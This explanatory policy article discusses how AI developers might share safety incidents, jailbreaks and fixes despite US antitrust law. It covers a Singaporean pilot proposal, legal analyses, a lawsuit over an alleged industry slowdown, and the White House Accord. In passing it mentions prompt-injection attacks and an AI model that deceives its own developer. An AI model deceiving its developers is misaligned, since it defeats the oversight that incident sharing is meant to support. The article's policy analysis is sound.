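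Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested in an online meeting with other leaders on 28 October 2026 that interested countries and organisations run a small pilot for sharing incident information before they build a larger system. The Straits Times reported that participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely.

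Wong wants governments and businesses that use AI models to contribute to the pilot, because they see serious failures and near misses that existing laws don't require anyone to report. These users have much less reason than developers to stay silent. A hospital that reports a dangerous mistake by its AI model loses no competitive edge to an AI developer, though it may worry about how its patients will react. The proposal left open who would receive the reports and whether contributors would have legal protection. The reporting laws don't get reports to developers, and the pilot won't either unless developers are among the recipients.

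### Why competition law gets in the way

Even developers that want to share with each other may hesitate because of antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

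Exchanging information can help companies collude without a formal agreement. For example, if two developers know each other's release dates, neither needs to hurry. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be much riskier. Access to an unreleased model falls in between, because the tester may infer commercial plans from it.

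An agreement to pause is the hardest case. Under a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, which Felstead analyses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop similar work. Disclosing an alarming test result would then be much less damaging to the developer, because rivals could not overtake it while it dealt with the problem. But the agreement would also limit output. Felstead considers a direct contract between the companies very risky under antitrust law, and an arrangement through an independent auditor somewhat easier to defend. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

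Even a small chance of losing in court can stop a useful exchange. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose sharing is worth $5 million to a developer but carries a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit over $200 million in customer losses. Triple damages would be $600 million, so the expected cost would be $6 million and the developer wouldn't share. If the court could award only the actual losses, the expected cost would be $2 million and the developer would share.

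The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers this kind of protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit damages to actual losses, and courts must apply the rule of reason. But the Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes such existing laws as only partial protection for a coordinated slowdown.

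### Guidelines and exemptions

In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies could consult. These included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would presume lawful, such as those between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The largest AI developers would probably have been too big to qualify, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge other cases. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC.

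In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by July, according to the blog post *The "Safety" Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) also described the update as still under way in July.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could extend the law on joint research to cover temporary pauses in response to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.
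- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about the risks of advanced AI models, as it has done for cybersecurity.
- The agencies could write new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, or at least a promise to apply the rule of reason.
- Developers could describe a planned exchange to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which explains how the department would be likely to respond.

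Guidelines and letters are quicker than legislation, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, and a new administration can change its mind.

The cybersecurity exemption, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets private companies exchange signs of cyber threats, and ways to defend against them, without violating antitrust law. Prompt injections and stolen passwords are more clearly cyber threats than a model that deceives its own developer. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some exchanges between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

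The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent pool. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. Developers relying on it would need to check that it was in force each time they shared something.

Competition officials have been more willing to offer guidance than an antitrust exemption. In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but none had asked to, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's job, argued that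 legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

If Kanter is right, developers can legally exchange more attacks and fixes than they have so far. But uncertainty about antitrust law led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to limit what they shared about companies copying their models. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to comment on that exchange specifically but said such cooperation was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

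### Could a safety pool become a cartel?

The market with six firms shows why critics worry about exclusive arrangements. If all six pool their findings, each earns 47. If five pool theirs and shut out the sixth, it leaves the market and the others earn 56 each, even without its findings. Excluding the sixth firm is also profitable when the findings are much smaller. If each finding cuts costs by 0.5 instead of 3, the sixth firm survives but earns only 9, compared with 22 as a member, and the other five earn 24 each instead of 22.

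Large developers could also use safety standards to keep competitors out. A company that helps write a test can choose one that its own model passes easily, or that a small company can't afford to run. The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the safety debate to consolidate their position, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*. Mistral competes with those companies and so has its own interest in the argument. Ferguson made a similar point from the regulator's side, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

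The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. One expert cited the engineers' case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help.

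The objection is strongest against agreements that limit what companies can sell and pools that exclude capable competitors. It is weak against publication, which gives small developers the same information as large ones. A confidential pool could partly address it by admitting any developer that meets published conditions and sending urgent fixes to everyone. Sharing fixes with outsiders would give members less reason to contribute, but the pool could limit this effect by reserving everything else for contributors.

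On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs allege that leaders of the other three companies agreed the same day, and that the resulting slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. In the essay, Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety.

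The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down alone, so a central question is whether the leaders' public statements amounted to an agreement. The suit does not challenge the exchange of jailbreaks or incident reports, so a ruling against the companies wouldn't make those exchanges illegal. But the suit shows how easily a request for safety cooperation can lead to a lawsuit, and the companies' later requests may have made officials more suspicious. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Developers that want only to exchange attacks and fixes would have a better chance if they made that request separately.

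### What the White House Accord leaves open

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its six signatories to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The government has therefore publicly endorsed meetings between these competitors, which should make the meetings themselves look less suspicious. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord is not a law, and that it doesn't name a common auditor or set a single testing method. A voluntary accord can't change the Sherman Act or prevent customers from suing.

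Agreeing on standards also doesn't require the companies to exchange findings. They could agree on how often to test for prompt injection without revealing any successful attacks. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord although they don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign.

In early December, the signatories agreed on dates for several of their commitments. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives deadlines of the end of 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The list includes no date for exchanging findings and no antitrust protection for companies that exchange them. The signatories could still use their meetings to draft a plan for exchanging only attacks, causes and fixes, without prices or release dates,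 and submit it to the Justice Department for a business review letter.
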